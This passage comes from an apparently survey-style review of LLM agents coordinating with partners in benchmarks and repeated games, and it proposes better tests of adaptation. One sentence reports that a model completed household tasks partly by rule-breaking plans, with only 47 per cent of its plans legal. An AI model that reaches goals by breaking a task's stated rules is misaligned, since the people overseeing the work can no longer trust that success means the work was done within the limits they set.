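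Theory of Scene also completed 97 to 98 per cent of episodes with partners that used ReAct or prediction, but those partners could change their choices too. A partner that always started from the bottom of the list, whatever its label, would be a harder test.

### Four kinds of coordination

In CoCoBench, the household benchmark mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues divide 897 tasks into four kinds, each with its own coordination score:

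- **Task allocation:** agents share out independent jobs. The score compares the team's time with that of a reference plan.
- **Sequential ordering:** agents must do things in the right order, such as closing a cabinet only after everything is inside. The score falls with each violation.
- **Mutual exclusion:** agents share a single tool, such as a knife. The score falls if they reach for it at the same time or take longer than the reference plan.
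- **Handoff:** one agent leaves objects on a table or in a container for another to collect. The score falls if objects pile up or the second agent has to wait.

A model can do well on one kind of task and very badly on another. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 95 per cent of allocation tasks but no handoff tasks, and Kimi-K2.6 completed 94 per cent of mutual-exclusion tasks but 4 per cent of ordering tasks. Teams can also complete tasks by breaking the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63 per cent of tasks, but only 47 per cent of its plans were legal.

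Those results come from teams with a central planner. Chen and colleagues also tested four models on 240 tasks with separate decision-makers. Average success fell from 48 per cent with the planner to 37 per cent without it, and letting the agents exchange messages raised it only to 40 per cent. The comparison shows how hard it is to coordinate with partial information, but the partners have no hidden preferences. A designer could add a hidden preference by giving the team two tables for handoffs and a partner that uses only one of them.

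### Repeated games with scripted partners

Some studies pair a language model with a partner that follows a fixed rule. The best-known early example is *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). In its version of Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose football or ballet in each of ten rounds. Both want to make the same choice, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. GPT-4 played with three scripted partners: one always chose football, one always chose ballet, and one alternated, starting with GPT-4's preferred option.

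GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite with the alternating partner. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards. When they asked for a prediction before each choice, it started alternating in round 6. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of prompt significantly improved coordination in later experiments and made people more likely to think they were playing with another person.

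GPT-4 evidently had information about its partner that it didn't use. But alternating with an alternating partner is weak evidence of adaptation. If the three scripts are equally common, an agent that always alternates matches its partner in 67 per cent of rounds, the highest score any fixed strategy can get when only matches count. An agent that works out which script its partner is following can reach 93 per cent. The researchers could test GPT-4 with the prediction prompt on all three scripts, and switch the partner's script halfway through.

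*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full test. Two players choose between A and B for 15 rounds, and each gets 5 points whenever their choices differ. They start from a round where they chose the same option. The partner's hidden type is how deeply it reasons. A level-0 partner responds to the situation without modelling the agent, a level-1 partner assumes the agent is level 0, and a level-2 partner assumes the agent is level 1.

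The adaptive agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, predicts what each type of partner would do next. It then acts on the prediction for the type that has matched its partner's choices most often. The table gives its score in the version where players remember one round. The last row is calculated from how the three types evidently behaved: levels 0 and 2 choose the opposite of the agent's last choice, and level 1 never changes its choice.

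| Agent | Level-0 partner | Level-1 partner | Level-2 partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons at level 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Always reasons at level 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 50 |
| Always reasons at level 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 |
| Adaptive agent | 75 | 70 | 75 | 73.3 |
| Switches once, then never changes | 70 | 75 | 70 | 71.7 |

Adaptation is worth less than 2 points out of 75, because a much simpler plan, switching in the first round and then staying put, would average 71.7. The adaptive agent seems to gain 23 points when compared with the best fixed level of reasoning. The three types also fall into only two groups, since levels 0 and 2 behave alike.

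Two copies of this adaptive agent scored zero together, because both kept adjusting in the same way. A version that chose among the types with some randomness scored 68 with a copy of itself and about 72 with the fixed partners. In an Overcooked kitchen with a mixture of partners, the adaptive agent took an average of 48 steps to deliver a soup, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning took 49.

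In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up with less than 120 units, all the players risk losing what they have left. The tested model played with five scripted partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. It wasn't told that they were scripts.

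The researchers found the best response to each script by trying every possible sequence of contributions. If the partners always give 0 or always give 4, the model can't change the outcome, so it should give nothing. No model consistently played the best responses, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

Adaptation is worth much more in this game. If the four scripts are equally common and the risk of loss is 90 per cent, always giving 2 earns 15.5 units on average, which is the best fixed score. An agent that gives nothing in the first round and then responds to what it has seen can average 21, which equals the informed ceiling.

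However, each player keeps its own savings, so a model that gives too much may be generous rather than inattentive. The standard prompt also says that the group "must" reach the target and hints at an equal split. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most gave less in games with no risk, where giving is pointless. A game with a shared reward would avoid this ambiguity.

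Other studies give mixed evidence about whether models respond to their partners. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a rule based on partners' recent actions best predicted agents' choices. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), agents' choices in a repeated dilemma depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that pairs of models coordinated better over repeated rounds of Battle of the Sexes, but both players could adjust, so the result doesn't show which one adapted.

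The naming game described earlier includes something like a partner swap. After 24 agents had agreed on a name, six of them began to insist on another, and in one run the whole group switched. With two of the models, the group kept its original name however many insistent agents the researchers tried. But an agent that meets the old name three quarters of the time should keep using it, so keeping the old name isn't necessarily a failure to adapt.

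In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), researchers trained a model to describe photographs to human listeners over repeated rounds. Its messages became 41 per cent shorter during a game, while success rose by 16 per cent. A model might learn to shorten its messages with everyone, and researchers could test for this by replacing the listener halfway through. If the short messages depend on what the original pair established, the model should return to longer ones with the new listener.

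The table applies three of the earlier requirements to the main tests in this section.

| Test | Hidden, fixed partner types | Best fixed score | Swap during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a hidden total | No | Missing | No |
| DivvyBench | No | Missing, but a shared fixed plan can succeed every time in two settings | No |
| CoCoBench | No | Missing | No |
| Battle of the Sexes with scripts | Yes | 67% of matches, by calculation | No |
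| Levels of reasoning | Yes | 71.7 of 75, by calculation | No |
| Shared pool with scripts | Yes | 15.5 of 21 at 90% risk, by calculation | No |

A language-model version of the three-route task could meet all three requirements. The experimenter would script the partner, name the routes after colours and shuffle their order for each player. The prompt would give the rules and the shared score without mentioning habits or adaptation. Besides swapping the partner during play, the experimenter could easily replace the model's record of the game with the record of a different partner, since the record is text in the prompt.

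The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate conversation that doesn't affect the game, which route its partner will take next. If the model answers correctly but keeps choosing another route, as GPT-4 did with the alternating partner, it is failing to act on its prediction. If it answers wrongly, it hasn't worked out the partner's habit.
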